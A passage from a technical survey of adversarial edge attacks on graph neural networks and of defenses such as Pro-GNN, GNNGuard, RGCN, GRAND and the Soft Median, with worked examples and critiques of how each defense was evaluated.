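| Classification loss | Errors on the labeled nodes | A clean graph helps the GCN classify |
| Distance to $A$ | Squared changes to the entries | The attacker changed only a few edges |
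| Feature smoothness | Heavy edges between unlike nodes | Linked nodes have similar features |
| Nuclear norm $\lVert S\rVert_*$ | The sum of the singular values | Nodes form communities, so a few patterns explain most links |
| L1 norm $\lVert S\rVert_1$ | The sum of the entries' absolute values | Each node has few neighbors |

The smoothness term is a gradual version of Jaccard pruning, and the nuclear norm is one of the low-rank approximation in SVD-GCN. Unlike a filter, Pro-GNN can give weight to a pair of nodes with no edge in $A$, so in principle it can restore edges that an attacker deleted. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are too large, the best solution is $S = 0$, and the GCN turns into an MLP.

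### Two kinds of shrinkage

Pro-GNN starts with $S = A$ and random weights for the GCN. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a gradient step on $S$, with step size $\eta$, to lower the classification loss, the distance to $A$ and the smoothness penalty.
2. It decomposes $S$ into its singular patterns and subtracts $\eta\beta$ from every singular value, stopping at zero.
3. It moves every entry of $S$ toward zero by $\eta\alpha$, again stopping at zero.
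4. It averages $S$ with its transpose to keep it symmetric, and cuts entries off at 0 and 1.
5. It holds $S$ fixed and trains the GCN's weights for a few steps.

The second and third steps replace gradient steps for the nuclear norm and the L1 norm, which have kinks at zero and so have no gradient at some points.

The small graph from the discussion of SVD-GCN shows what the shrinkage does. Its hub and nine neighbors contribute singular values of 3 and 3, and a separate pair of linked papers contributes 1 and 1. Suppose, leaving aside the other steps, that each round subtracts 0.5 from the singular values and 0.1 from the entries.

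| | Each link of the hub | Link between the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1, singular values | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Round 1, entries | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Round 2, singular values | 0.57 | 0 |
| Round 2, entries | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first step, the hub's singular values fall from 3 to 2.5, so its links keep 2.5/3 of their weight. The pair's singular values fall from 1 to 0.5, which halves the weight of its link. In the second round, the pair's singular values are 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 to be subtracted, so the link disappears. In practice, the amounts subtracted are much smaller, and the gradient step pulls $S$ back toward $A$ in every round.

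SVD-GCN keeps the strongest patterns in full and discards the rest, whereas Pro-GNN subtracts the same amount from the strength of every pattern, so the weakest vanish first. Both methods favor edges to well-connected nodes. A false edge from an outside paper to the hub would keep 84 percent of its weight after the first step, while the edge between the pair, which may be genuine, would keep 50 percent.

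The decomposition makes Pro-GNN slow. The computation needed for a full singular value decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so each one takes roughly 500 times as much on Pubmed (19,717 nodes) as on Cora ML (2,485). Memory is also a problem because $S$ is a dense matrix, which would have nearly 29 billion entries for the arXiv graph. Jin and colleagues gave no running times, but Mujkanovic and colleagues reported that their experiments with Pro-GNN and GRAND, another of the seven defenses, took several GPU days, while most of their other experiments took a few hours.

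### The original results

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against poisoning on Citeseer, Pubmed, a graph of political blogs called Polblogs, and a version of Cora with the same size as Cora ML in the 2022 study. They trained on 10 percent of the nodes and averaged over ten runs. These are the accuracies on Cora under Metattack:

| Edges changed | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
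| 0% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 69.7% |

With 25 percent of the edges changed, Pro-GNN also raised accuracy from 56.9 to 69.0 percent on Citeseer and from 75.5 to 86.8 percent on Pubmed. The blogs have no features, so Jin and colleagues left out the smoothness term for that dataset, and accuracy rose from 49.2 to 63.2 percent.

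They also ran the GCN without any edges, which makes it an MLP. It reached 62.1 percent accuracy on Cora, so at the largest attack budget, discarding the graph would have worked better than using Jaccard-GCN or SVD-GCN. Pro-GNN stayed more than seven points above the MLP.

The local attacks used Nettack, with one to five changes per target. On Citeseer, with five changes, Pro-GNN classified 23 percentage points more of the targets correctly than the GCN, and 11 more than the other defenses. All targets had more than ten neighbors, so five changes were less than half of a target's degree. Pro-GNN also did best when random edges were added, up to as many as the graph originally had.

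Jin and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on Cora. At a budget of 25 percent, removing the smoothness term lowered accuracy from 69.7 to 56.5 percent, but at 5 percent the term made no useful difference. When they used one term at a time, the nuclear norm helped most. Learning the graph first and then training the GCN gave 73.7 percent accuracy at a budget of 5 percent, far below the 82.3 percent of joint training. At 25 percent, the two-stage version did slightly better than joint training, with 70.6 percent against 69.7.

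In the learned graphs for Pubmed and Polblogs, the edges Metattack added had much lower weights than ordinary edges, so Pro-GNN worked as intended against that attack. But Jin and colleagues had chosen the penalties by studying Metattack, and they used it again as the global attack in their tests without adapting it to Pro-GNN. They based their conclusion that Pro-GNN can defend against various types of attacks on tests with two transfer attacks and random noise.

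### An attack that worked for only one random seed

Pro-GNN is hard to attack because the graph the GCN finally uses doesn't exist until training ends. The attacker changes $A$, and training then turns $A$ into $S$ over hundreds of alternating steps. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around the approximation in SVD-GCN with one mathematical idea, but Pro-GNN required a collection of fixes, work they describe as "engineering and tinkering".

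They first tried a poisoning attack that took less computation, running PGD on a trained Pro-GNN and then retraining Pro-GNN on the altered graph. The attack worked only if the retraining used the same random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the GCN's starting weights. With another seed, most of the damage disappeared, probably because the classification loss helps shape $S$, so different starting weights lead to different learned graphs as well as different networks.

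In a real poisoning attack the defender trains after the attacker has finished, so the attacker can't normally know the seed. If the dependence on the seed had been unavoidable, it would have protected the defender.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided it by training several auxiliary models on the clean graph, each with its own seed, and picking one at random for every PGD step. Suppose one false edge raises the loss by 0.9 on the first of three models and by nothing on the other two, while another edge raises it by 0.4 on all three. PGD on the first model alone selects the first edge. Over many steps with random models, the first edge raises the loss by 0.3 on average and the second by 0.4, so PGD selects the second, which also harms models not used in the attack. Using several models made the attack much less dependent on the seed.

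Training several copies of Pro-GNN would have been slow, so they left the nuclear norm out of the auxiliary models. This did not weaken the attack. They also used random restarts, because PGD sometimes failed to reach a graph with a high loss.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also attacked Pro-GNN with Meta-PGD, which follows gradients back through the whole training run. They again dropped the nuclear norm during the search, this time because its shrinkage step isn't differentiable everywhere. The search still stalled quickly from the unaltered graph, but it made progress when they started it from a perturbation that Meta-PGD had already found against an ordinary GCN. They report that the attack succeeded only with all of these fixes together. They always measured the damage on the complete Pro-GNN, including the nuclear norm.

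The fixes improved the attack's search without increasing its budget, so the early attempts could have produced the same damaging graphs but failed to find them. A researcher who had run ordinary PGD, retrained with a new seed and stopped there would have reported that the defense withstood an adaptive attack, mistaking a difficult optimization problem for robustness.

In Pro-GNN's original tests, the nuclear norm was the most useful single term against Metattack. But perturbations that Mujkanovic and colleagues found while ignoring this term also worked against the full defense. Although the term slowed training and made gradients awkward, it gave little protection against an attacker who ignored it.

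Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned Pro-GNN for robustness before the final tests, so poor settings don't explain the failure either. Of the seven defenses, they name only two that kept some advantage over the GCN in some settings, and Pro-GNN is not one of them.

### Training a detector for false edges

*Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (2022) keeps most of the Pro-GNN objective but also compares the learned graph with powers of the normalized adjacency matrix. The entry for two nodes in the $k$-th power is large when many paths of $k$ links connect them. Few such paths connect the two ends of a false edge between distant parts of the graph. An attacker can respond by linking nodes that already share neighbors, or by adding edges that create such paths for one another.

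Other methods train a model to recognize false edges. *EDoG* (2022) does this for attacked graphs, and *ADEdgeDrop* (2024) trains an edge predictor together with the GNN. *ADEdgeDrop* builds a line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node and two nodes are linked if their edges share an endpoint. The predictor selects which edges the GNN should ignore, and the GNN's outputs feed back into the predictor. During this training, PGD adjusts perturbations to make the predictions more robust. PGD is part of the defense here, so it can't replace testing the finished model with an attack.

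A defense that relies on a known property of false edges is vulnerable to an attacker who also knows that property, as Pro-GNN was. To address this weakness, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, treated false edges as out-of-distribution examples, meaning examples unlike the model's usual data. During training, their method attacks the graph and collects the edges that the attack adds. It then trains several detectors to separate these edges from the graph's initial edges.

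The detectors can learn combinations of signs that nobody wrote down as a rule. But they learn from the attacks used in training, so they may miss edges added by a different attack. If poisoning has already added edges to the initial graph, the detectors are also trained with some false edges labeled as normal.

Li and colleagues built adaptive attacks against their own detectors and report good robustness across more than 25,000 perturbed graphs. They also found a trade-off between an attack's strength and how easily the defense can counter it. As with LLM4RGNN, though, the good robustness results could also come from a weak search for harmful edges.

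Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use such detectors differently in *GPROMPTSHIELD*. They start with a GNN trained on clean graphs, freeze its weights, and adapt it to a new task by learning small vectors, or prompts, added to the nodes' features. If a detector flags an edge, they keep the edge and give both of its endpoints a special prompt to offset the damage. Nodes with few neighbors or with unlike neighbors get prompts of their own.

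### Generating new nodes: the Robust Graph Diffusion Model

In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the Robust Graph Diffusion Model, which also leaves the attacker's edges in place. It adds artificial labeled nodes with relatively clean connections, so the classifier has more good examples to learn from.

The method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node and its neighborhood into a short vector and then reconstructs them. A learned mask selects which edges the autoencoder uses, and a penalty encourages the vectors to have low rank. A diffusion model then learns to produce new vectors for a chosen class by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The autoencoder turns each new vector into a node with features and edges to existing nodes. Any GNN can then train on the enlarged graph.

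When Metattack changed 25 percent of the edges in Cora, RGDM raised a GCN's accuracy from 47.5 to 61.4 percent and Pro-GNN's from 69.7 to 72.3 percent. Even with RGDM, the GCN's accuracy was slightly below the 62.1 percent that Jin and colleagues got without any edges. RGDM also raised the accuracy of SG-GSR, a stronger recent defense, from 77.8 to 79.1 percent. Some of the benefit is unrelated to attacks, since RGDM improved the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph by 1.7 points.

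Wang and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the generator, the mask, the low-rank penalty and SG-GSR. This attacker runs Metattack on the enlarged graph and may flip edges at both artificial and original nodes. The budget is 25 percent of the number of original edges, or about 1,267 flips on Cora. A second version of the attack also computes gradients through the mask. The mask makes yes-or-no decisions, so the attack uses the real decisions to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

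Each cell gives the accuracy of SG-GSR alone, followed by its accuracy with RGDM:

| Graph | Standard Metattack | Attack on the enlarged graph | Attack also through the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

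This test is more serious than most defenses get, but the attacker could differentiate through only a small part of what it knew about the defense. In the first version, the artificial nodes already exist when the attack begins. A poisoning attacker would normally change the original graph before the generator trains on it, and could look for edges that make the generator produce misleading nodes. Wang and colleagues say that knowing the diffusion model is not the same as differentiating through its sampling steps. They also describe the attack as optimizing Metattack's surrogate, so it is unclear whether any gradients passed through SG-GSR itself.

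The results are another reason to suspect that the search was weak. An attack aimed at RGDM should shrink its lead over plain SG-GSR, but the lead grew on all four graphs, from 1.3 to 3.0 points on Cora. When the gradients included the mask, the lead shrank on all four, to 2.4 points on Cora. Including the mask made the attack stronger, but the attack still leaves out the generator's sampling. Part of the lead may also come from dilution, because the same number of flips is a smaller share of a larger graph. Wang and colleagues do not claim immunity to other adaptive attacks.

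An attack through the whole generator would face the same problem as an attack on Pro-GNN. Every run of the diffusion model produces different artificial nodes, so flips that work against one set may fail against the next. The attacker could train several generators with different seeds and pick one at random for each step, but training each one would be slow. On Pubmed, the autoencoder alone took 153 minutes to train on an Nvidia A100.

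## Down-weighting suspicious signals inside the network: GNNGuard, Gaussian GCNs and GRAND

Pro-GNN and the graph filters change the adjacency matrix that the GCN uses. Three other defenses in the 2022 study keep the input graph but change how the network processes it. GNNGuard weights each neighbor by its similarity to the node. RGCN gives each hidden feature a variance and shrinks those with high variance. GRAND trains with the features of half the nodes missing, so the network learns not to rely on any single neighbor.

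### GNNGuard: weighting neighbors by similarity

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) is based on the same observation as Jaccard-GCN, that the most damaging attacks add edges between unlike nodes. Jaccard-GCN compares the nodes' words once, before training, whereas GNNGuard compares nodes again in every layer, using the hidden vectors computed so far. It can be added to many kinds of GNN.

For a node $u$ and its neighbor $v$, GNNGuard computes $s_{uv}$, the same cosine similarity as in Cosine-GCN, from their hidden vectors. It then rescales the similarities so that the weights of the $n$ neighbors and of the node itself add up to 1:

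$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ differ, because each node divides by its own total. A small classifier with learned weights takes both numbers and deletes the edge if its output is below 0.5. Finally, GNNGuard mixes the remaining weights $\hat\alpha$ with those of the previous layer:

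$$\omega^{(k)}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{(k-1)}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^{(k)}_{uv}.$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is also learned. Without this smoothing, many edges could vanish from one layer to the next, which would make training unstable.

The published code differs from the paper. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who attacked the version in the code, found the learned pruning switched off. The code instead deletes every edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. After rescaling, it also replaces each nonzero weight $w$ with $e^w$, a step missing from the paper's equations.

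A small example shows that these changes matter. A node has three similar neighbors, with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a dissimilar fourth. The table gives each neighbor's share of the total weight, before the learned pruning in the paper's version and before the usual degree normalization in the code's version.

| | Fourth at 0.05, paper | Fourth at 0.05, code | Fourth at 0.15, paper | Fourth at 0.15, code |
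| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbor at 0.6 | 0.310 | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Neighbor at 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.212 |
| Neighbor at 0.4 | 0.206 | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| Dissimilar neighbor | 0.026 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.172 |
| The node itself | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.200 | 0.191 |

If the fourth neighbor's similarity is 0.05, it falls below the cutoff and the code drops it. At 0.15 the code keeps it, and its share of 0.172 is close to the 0.2 it would get if all five shares were equal. The exponential turns weights between 0 and 1 into weights between 1 and 2.72, which removes most of the differences. Most of the code's effect therefore comes from the cutoff, and GNNGuard behaves much like a similarity filter applied once per layer. The cutoff is also low. In the first layer, two papers with 20 words each reach a cosine similarity of 0.1 if they share two words.

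### The evidence for GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five kinds of GNN and tested them on four graphs, always against poisoning. In the local tests, Nettack could make as many changes as the target had neighbors. These are the percentages of targets that a GCN classified correctly after the attack, with each defense:

| Graph | No defense | RGCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
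| Cora | 25.0 | 21.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| arXiv (31,971 papers) | 23.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

One example in the GNNGuard paper is an article on peer-to-peer networks that has four citations. Nettack added four false links from it to papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained GNN assigned the article to that field. With GNNGuard, the GNN again classified it as internet technology, with a confidence of 0.489, compared with 0.536 before the attack.

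Zhang and Zitnik concluded that GNNGuard restores accuracy to about its level without an attack. On Citeseer, they compared the 72.0 percent in the table with 72.1 percent for an unattacked GCN. But the 72.1 percent is accuracy over the whole test set, while the 40 targets were all nodes that were classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy on these nodes should therefore have started near 100 percent, and Nettack still broke more than a quarter of them. The mismatch also explains why JK-Net, another type of GNN, appeared to do better under attack (77.5 percent) than without one (72.4 percent).

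Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1 to 72.9 percent when 25 percent of the edges were changed, but only from 77.1 to 77.6 percent when 5 percent were changed. On the clean graph, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the arXiv graph under Nettack, removing the pruning lowered the accuracy of a GCN with GNNGuard from 42.5 to 35.0 percent, and removing the smoothing lowered it to 40.5 percent. The published code has the learned pruning switched off, so it is unclear which form of pruning this test measured.

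### Getting gradients through GNNGuard

None of these attacks took GNNGuard's weights into account. An attacker who wants to can't reuse the training code unchanged, because it treats the weights as constants when it computes gradients. The adjacency matrix affects the network only through those weights, so the attacker would get no gradient for any edge.

Mujkanovic and colleagues made two further adjustments. The code divides each node's similarities by their sum, or by 1 if the sum is below a small constant $\epsilon$. The original $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ still allowed division by very small numbers, which makes gradients unstable, so they raised it to $10^{-2}$ during the attack. They also moved the cutoff at 0.1 to a place in the computation where it doesn't suppress gradients for the adjacency matrix's entries.

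The second adjustment avoids a zero gradient for filtered edges, even though a zero gradient was useful to the attacker against Jaccard-GCN. The difference is probably that Jaccard-GCN compares words, which the attack doesn't change, so a filtered edge stays filtered. GNNGuard's later comparisons use hidden vectors, which depend on the edges. A pair of nodes below the cutoff at the start of the attack may be above it later, and PGD will miss that pair if its gradient is always zero.

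The successful attacks on GNNGuard flipped edges between nodes with very similar features. These nodes also shared a class more often than those in attacks on an undefended GCN, so GNNGuard did block some harmful edges that Jaccard-GCN let through. Deletions made up a larger share of the changes, although most were still insertions. This makes sense because GNNGuard can reduce the weight of a false edge but can't restore a missing one. Deletions also explain part of the similarity, because the measurements include deleted edges and genuine edges mostly join similar papers.

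### RGCN: hidden states with a variance

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), replaced each hidden number with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a variance. A matrix $M$ holds the means and a matrix $V$ the variances. The first layer computes both from the node's own features, without using any edges:

$$M^{(1)} = \text{ELU}\big(X W_M^{(0)}\big), \qquad V^{(1)} = \text{ReLU}\big(X W_V^{(0)}\big).$$

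ELU is a relative of ReLU that allows negative values, which means can take and variances can't. Each later layer first computes a factor $\alpha^{(l)} = \exp(-\gamma V^{(l)})$ for every number and then aggregates over neighbors:

$$M^{(l+1)} = \text{ELU}\big(\hat A\,(M^{(l)} \circ \alpha^{(l)})\,W_M^{(l)}\big),$$

$$V^{(l+1)} = \text{ReLU}\big((\hat A \circ \hat A)\,(V^{(l)} \circ \alpha^{(l)} \circ \alpha^{(l)})\,W_V^{(l)}\big).$$

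Here $\hat A$ is the normalized adjacency matrix of the GCN. The second equation squares the weights because multiplying a random number by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, which scales a number with a variance of 0.1 to 90 percent of its size and one with a variance of 2 to 14 percent.

After the last layer, RGCN draws a random sample for each node $i$,

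$$z_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon \circ \sqrt{v_i}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

and a softmax turns $z_i$ into class probabilities. All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, so gradients can pass through the mean $\mu_i$ and the variance $v_i$ during training.

Training also adds a penalty on the first layer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution is from a standard Gaussian. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, it is

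$$\tfrac12\left(v + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln v\right).$$

The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches 0. Without the penalty, the network could avoid sampling noise by setting all variances close to 0, and the factor $\alpha$ would then have no effect.

### Does a false edge raise the variance?

RGCN should help if attacked nodes have high variances. Zhu and colleagues expected this because attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities, which gives the target conflicting information. They hoped that this conflict would raise the target's variance and that the factor $\alpha$ would then keep the attack from spreading to its neighbors.

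The equations don't measure such a conflict, though. Suppose a node averages two neighbors, each with a variance of 0.1 and a weight of one half. The variance of the average is $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, whether both neighbors have a mean of +1 or one has +1 and the other has −1. The formula for the variance of a sum of independent numbers doesn't include their means.

The factor for a false neighbor also depends only on that neighbor's variance, not on whether the neighbor agrees with the target. An attacker can look for low-variance nodes of another class, which keep nearly their full weight as neighbors. If the target's variance did rise, that could even hurt the target, because $\alpha$ also shrinks the vector the target passes to itself through its self-link.

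As supporting evidence, Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack on three citation graphs, with up to ten changes per target, and found that the targets' average first-layer variance rose with the number of changes. According to the paper's equations, however, this layer doesn't use the edges, so a false edge can affect its variances only by changing the weights learned in retraining. To show that the variance identifies attacked nodes, they would have needed to compare the targets with untouched nodes in the same model.

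According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the published code applies the learned weights before aggregating instead of after, and its first layer also aggregates over neighbors. If Zhu and colleagues measured the variance after that aggregation, a false edge could change it directly. But the change would still come from the neighbors' variances and degrees, not from disagreement between their means.

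### RGCN under attack

In the original tests, RGCN consistently did better than a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. The attacks added random edges or used Nettack or RL-S2V, an evasion attack based on reinforcement learning. All targets of the local attacks had more than ten neighbors. Accuracy still fell quickly for all three models when Nettack changed the target's own edges. When Zhu and colleagues added random edges to Cora, every positive value of $\gamma$ they tried worked better than zero. They described the architecture as general to any attack strategy, but none of the attacks they tested had been adapted to it.

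Zhang and Zitnik's results above are less favorable to RGCN, which did slightly worse than an undefended GCN against Nettack on Cora. They suggested that the Gaussian layers can't absorb the effect of the false edges when all of them are close to the target. But when Nettack could change only the edges of the target's neighbors, RGCN classified 60.5 percent of the targets correctly, compared with 41.0 percent for the GCN.

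Every step of RGCN is differentiable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues could attack it adaptively by running the usual gradient attacks directly on the model. Their only change was to a constant that the code adds to the variance before taking the square root. They raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ for the poisoning attacks that follow gradients back through training. With the smaller constant, the slope of the square root can reach 5,000 near zero, and such factors can multiply over many training steps. The larger constant limits the slope to 5.

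The attacked edges also suggest that the variances did little to restrict the attacker. The node pairs attacked in RGCN were at least as dissimilar as those attacked in the undefended GCN, so, unlike with GNNGuard, the attacker didn't have to look for inconspicuous neighbors.

### GRAND: training with missing neighbors

In *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced GRAND mainly to classify nodes accurately from few labels, with robustness as a secondary goal. GRAND makes random changes during training so that the network depends less on particular neighbors. It doesn't try to identify false edges.

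In every training round, GRAND sets the entire feature vector of each node to zero with probability $\delta = 0.5$. It doubles the remaining vectors, so the average stays the same. It then spreads the resulting features $\tilde X$ over the graph and averages the results of 0 to $K$ steps:

$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^k \tilde X.$$

An MLP classifies each node from its row of $\bar X$. GRAND runs this process $S$ times with different random choices, where $S$ was two to four in the original experiments, and adds a penalty when the $S$ predictions for a node disagree.

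To compute this penalty, GRAND averages the predictions for a node, then sharpens the average into a target by raising each class probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. The penalty is the squared distance between each prediction and this target. Suppose two versions of the graph give a paper probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 for "theory", with "neural networks" as the only other class. The average is 0.6, and with $T = 0.5$ the target becomes $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2) = 0.69$. Training then pulls both predictions toward 0.69. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it applies to every node.

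Because each neighbor's features are missing half of the time, the network can't rely on any single neighbor. The $k = 0$ term may also help, because it gives a node's own features a fixed share of $1/(K+1)$, which no edge attack can reduce. In the original settings, this share was one third on Citeseer and one ninth on Cora.

But GRAND drops features only during training. When it makes predictions, every false neighbor contributes in full, and the weights in $\hat A$ don't depend on how similar two nodes are. Dropping features at random also prepares the network only for random losses, whereas an attacker can choose several false neighbors that all push the prediction in the same direction.

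On clean graphs, GRAND reached 85.4 percent accuracy on Cora and 75.4 percent on Citeseer, 3.9 and 5.1 points more than a GCN. Feng and colleagues tested robustness only on Cora. After they added 10 percent random edges, accuracy fell by 7 percent for GRAND, 12 percent for the GCN and 37 percent for GAT. Under Metattack, GRAND's lead grew with the number of changed edges. That comparison favored GRAND, however, because Feng and colleagues searched for a new value of $K$ at each attack strength and report no similar search for the other two models.

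### Attacking GRAND

GRAND's random node dropping doesn't hinder an evasion attack, because the trained model predicts without it. Poisoning is harder, because the attacker has to follow gradients through a training process that drops different nodes every time. The same edge may look harmful in one run and harmless in the next because one of its endpoints was dropped in some rounds.

Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in every step of Metattack and Meta-PGD, so that any change in the loss came from the edges. With Pro-GNN they had instead varied the seed to keep the attack from fitting one particular model. They also saved memory by reducing the number of random versions per training round to one, and wrote their own gradient computation for the propagation step.

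Even so, Meta-PGD did not find strong perturbations when it started from scratch, presumably because it got stuck in a local optimum. Starting from a successful attack on an ordinary GCN wasn't enough either, which surprised Mujkanovic and colleagues. The attack worked well when they started from a perturbation that Meta-PGD had found against Pro-GNN.

The edges that worked best against GRAND were quite different from those used against GNNGuard. Attacks on GRAND joined even more dissimilar nodes than attacks on the undefended GCN, which makes sense because GRAND never compares a node with its neighbors. Deleting edges was also unusually effective. GRAND's code differs only slightly from the paper in that it scales the features down when making predictions instead of scaling them up during training, and both versions keep the two stages consistent.

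GRAND and a network that aggregates with a soft median were the only two defenses that kept some advantage over the GCN. GRAND's advantage was smaller than originally reported, and it did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML. Part of this advantage may also reflect the difficulty of attacking GRAND. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that many researchers have refined attacks on the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably closer to the true value than any defense's.

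## Replacing the average with a robust estimator

GNNGuard, RGCN and GRAND all combine neighbors with a weighted average, which a single extreme value can move arbitrarily far. Statisticians have studied estimators that resist such outliers since the 1960s. The Soft Median uses one of these estimators in a GNN. It and GRAND were the only defenses that kept some advantage over the GCN in the 2022 study.

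### Breakdown points

Suppose a node has three neighbors, and each neighbor's hidden vector is a single number: 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean and the median are both 1.0. An attacker now adds false neighbors with a value of 9.

| False neighbors | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.05 |

With an even number of values, the median is the midpoint of the two middle ones. If the single false neighbor had a value of 900, the mean would rise to about 226, while the median would stay at 1.05. With three false neighbors, the median lies midway between 1.1 and 9, and the attacker can move it anywhere by choosing more extreme neighbors.

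The breakdown point of an estimator $t$ is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far:

$$\varepsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} \;:\; \sup_{\tilde X_m} \big\|t(X) - t(\tilde X_m)\big\| = \infty\right\}.$$

$X$ contains the $n$ original values, and $\tilde X_m$ is any version with $m$ of them replaced. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The median's breakdown point approaches one half, the best possible value for an estimator that shifts and rotates along with the data. If the attacker adds values instead of replacing them, the median stays bounded as long as the original values outnumber the added ones.

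*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) applied this idea to GNNs, treating false edges as extra inputs to a node's aggregation step. In one example with false edges from Nettack, outliers making up about a quarter of the inputs were enough to push the average outside the region spanned by the genuine neighbors.

But a high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite, and an attacker needs only enough error to move a node across the boundary between two classes. Geisler and colleagues derive a bound on the error, but for a node with five inputs, all within a distance of 1 from the clean estimate, it still allows a shift of up to 6. The attacker can't choose arbitrarily extreme vectors, however, because false neighbors have to be existing nodes.

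### From the median to a trainable layer

A GNN needs an aggregation step that is fast and has useful gradients. Geisler and colleagues tried several estimators from robust statistics and rejected them. Some took too long to compute in every layer, and some designed for high-dimensional data failed to filter out many false edges, perhaps because a node has too few neighbors.

They instead started from the medoid, the input whose total distance to all the other inputs is smallest. Their Soft Medoid replaces this choice of one input with a weighted average, in which input $i$ gets the weight

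$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_q\|\right)}.$$

Inputs close to the others get large weights, and remote ones get weights near zero. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the mean. For any finite $T$, the breakdown point is the same as the median's, because an outlier's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance, which more than offsets its larger value.

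The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of inputs, so its cost grows with the square of the neighborhood's size. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced the cheaper Soft Median. It first computes the dimension-wise median $\bar x$, which is the ordinary median of each coordinate taken separately. It then weights each input by its distance from that point:

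$$s_v = \frac{\exp\big(-\|\bar x - x_v\|/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big(-\|\bar x - x_u\|/(T\sqrt d)\big)},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The cost now grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, and the breakdown point stays the same. In the GNN, the layer multiplies these weights by the usual edge weights and rescales the products so that their sum doesn't change. At a very high temperature this gives the ordinary GCN.

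For the example with one false neighbor at 9, the dimension-wise median is 1.05. The Soft Median then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Weight of 0.9 | Weight of 1.0 | Weight of 1.1 | Weight of 9 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.000 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.132 | 2.05 |
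| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the layer effectively averages the three genuine neighbors. But with three false neighbors, the result is 5.2 because the median has moved.

An attacker can do more damage with a false neighbor whose value is 2 than with one whose value is 9. The 2 is close enough to the other values to keep a weight of about 0.12, and it moves the result from 1.00 to 1.13, while the 9 has almost no effect. Against a plain average, the attacker would choose the most extreme neighbor available, so edges computed on a GCN are likely to be poor choices against the robust estimator.

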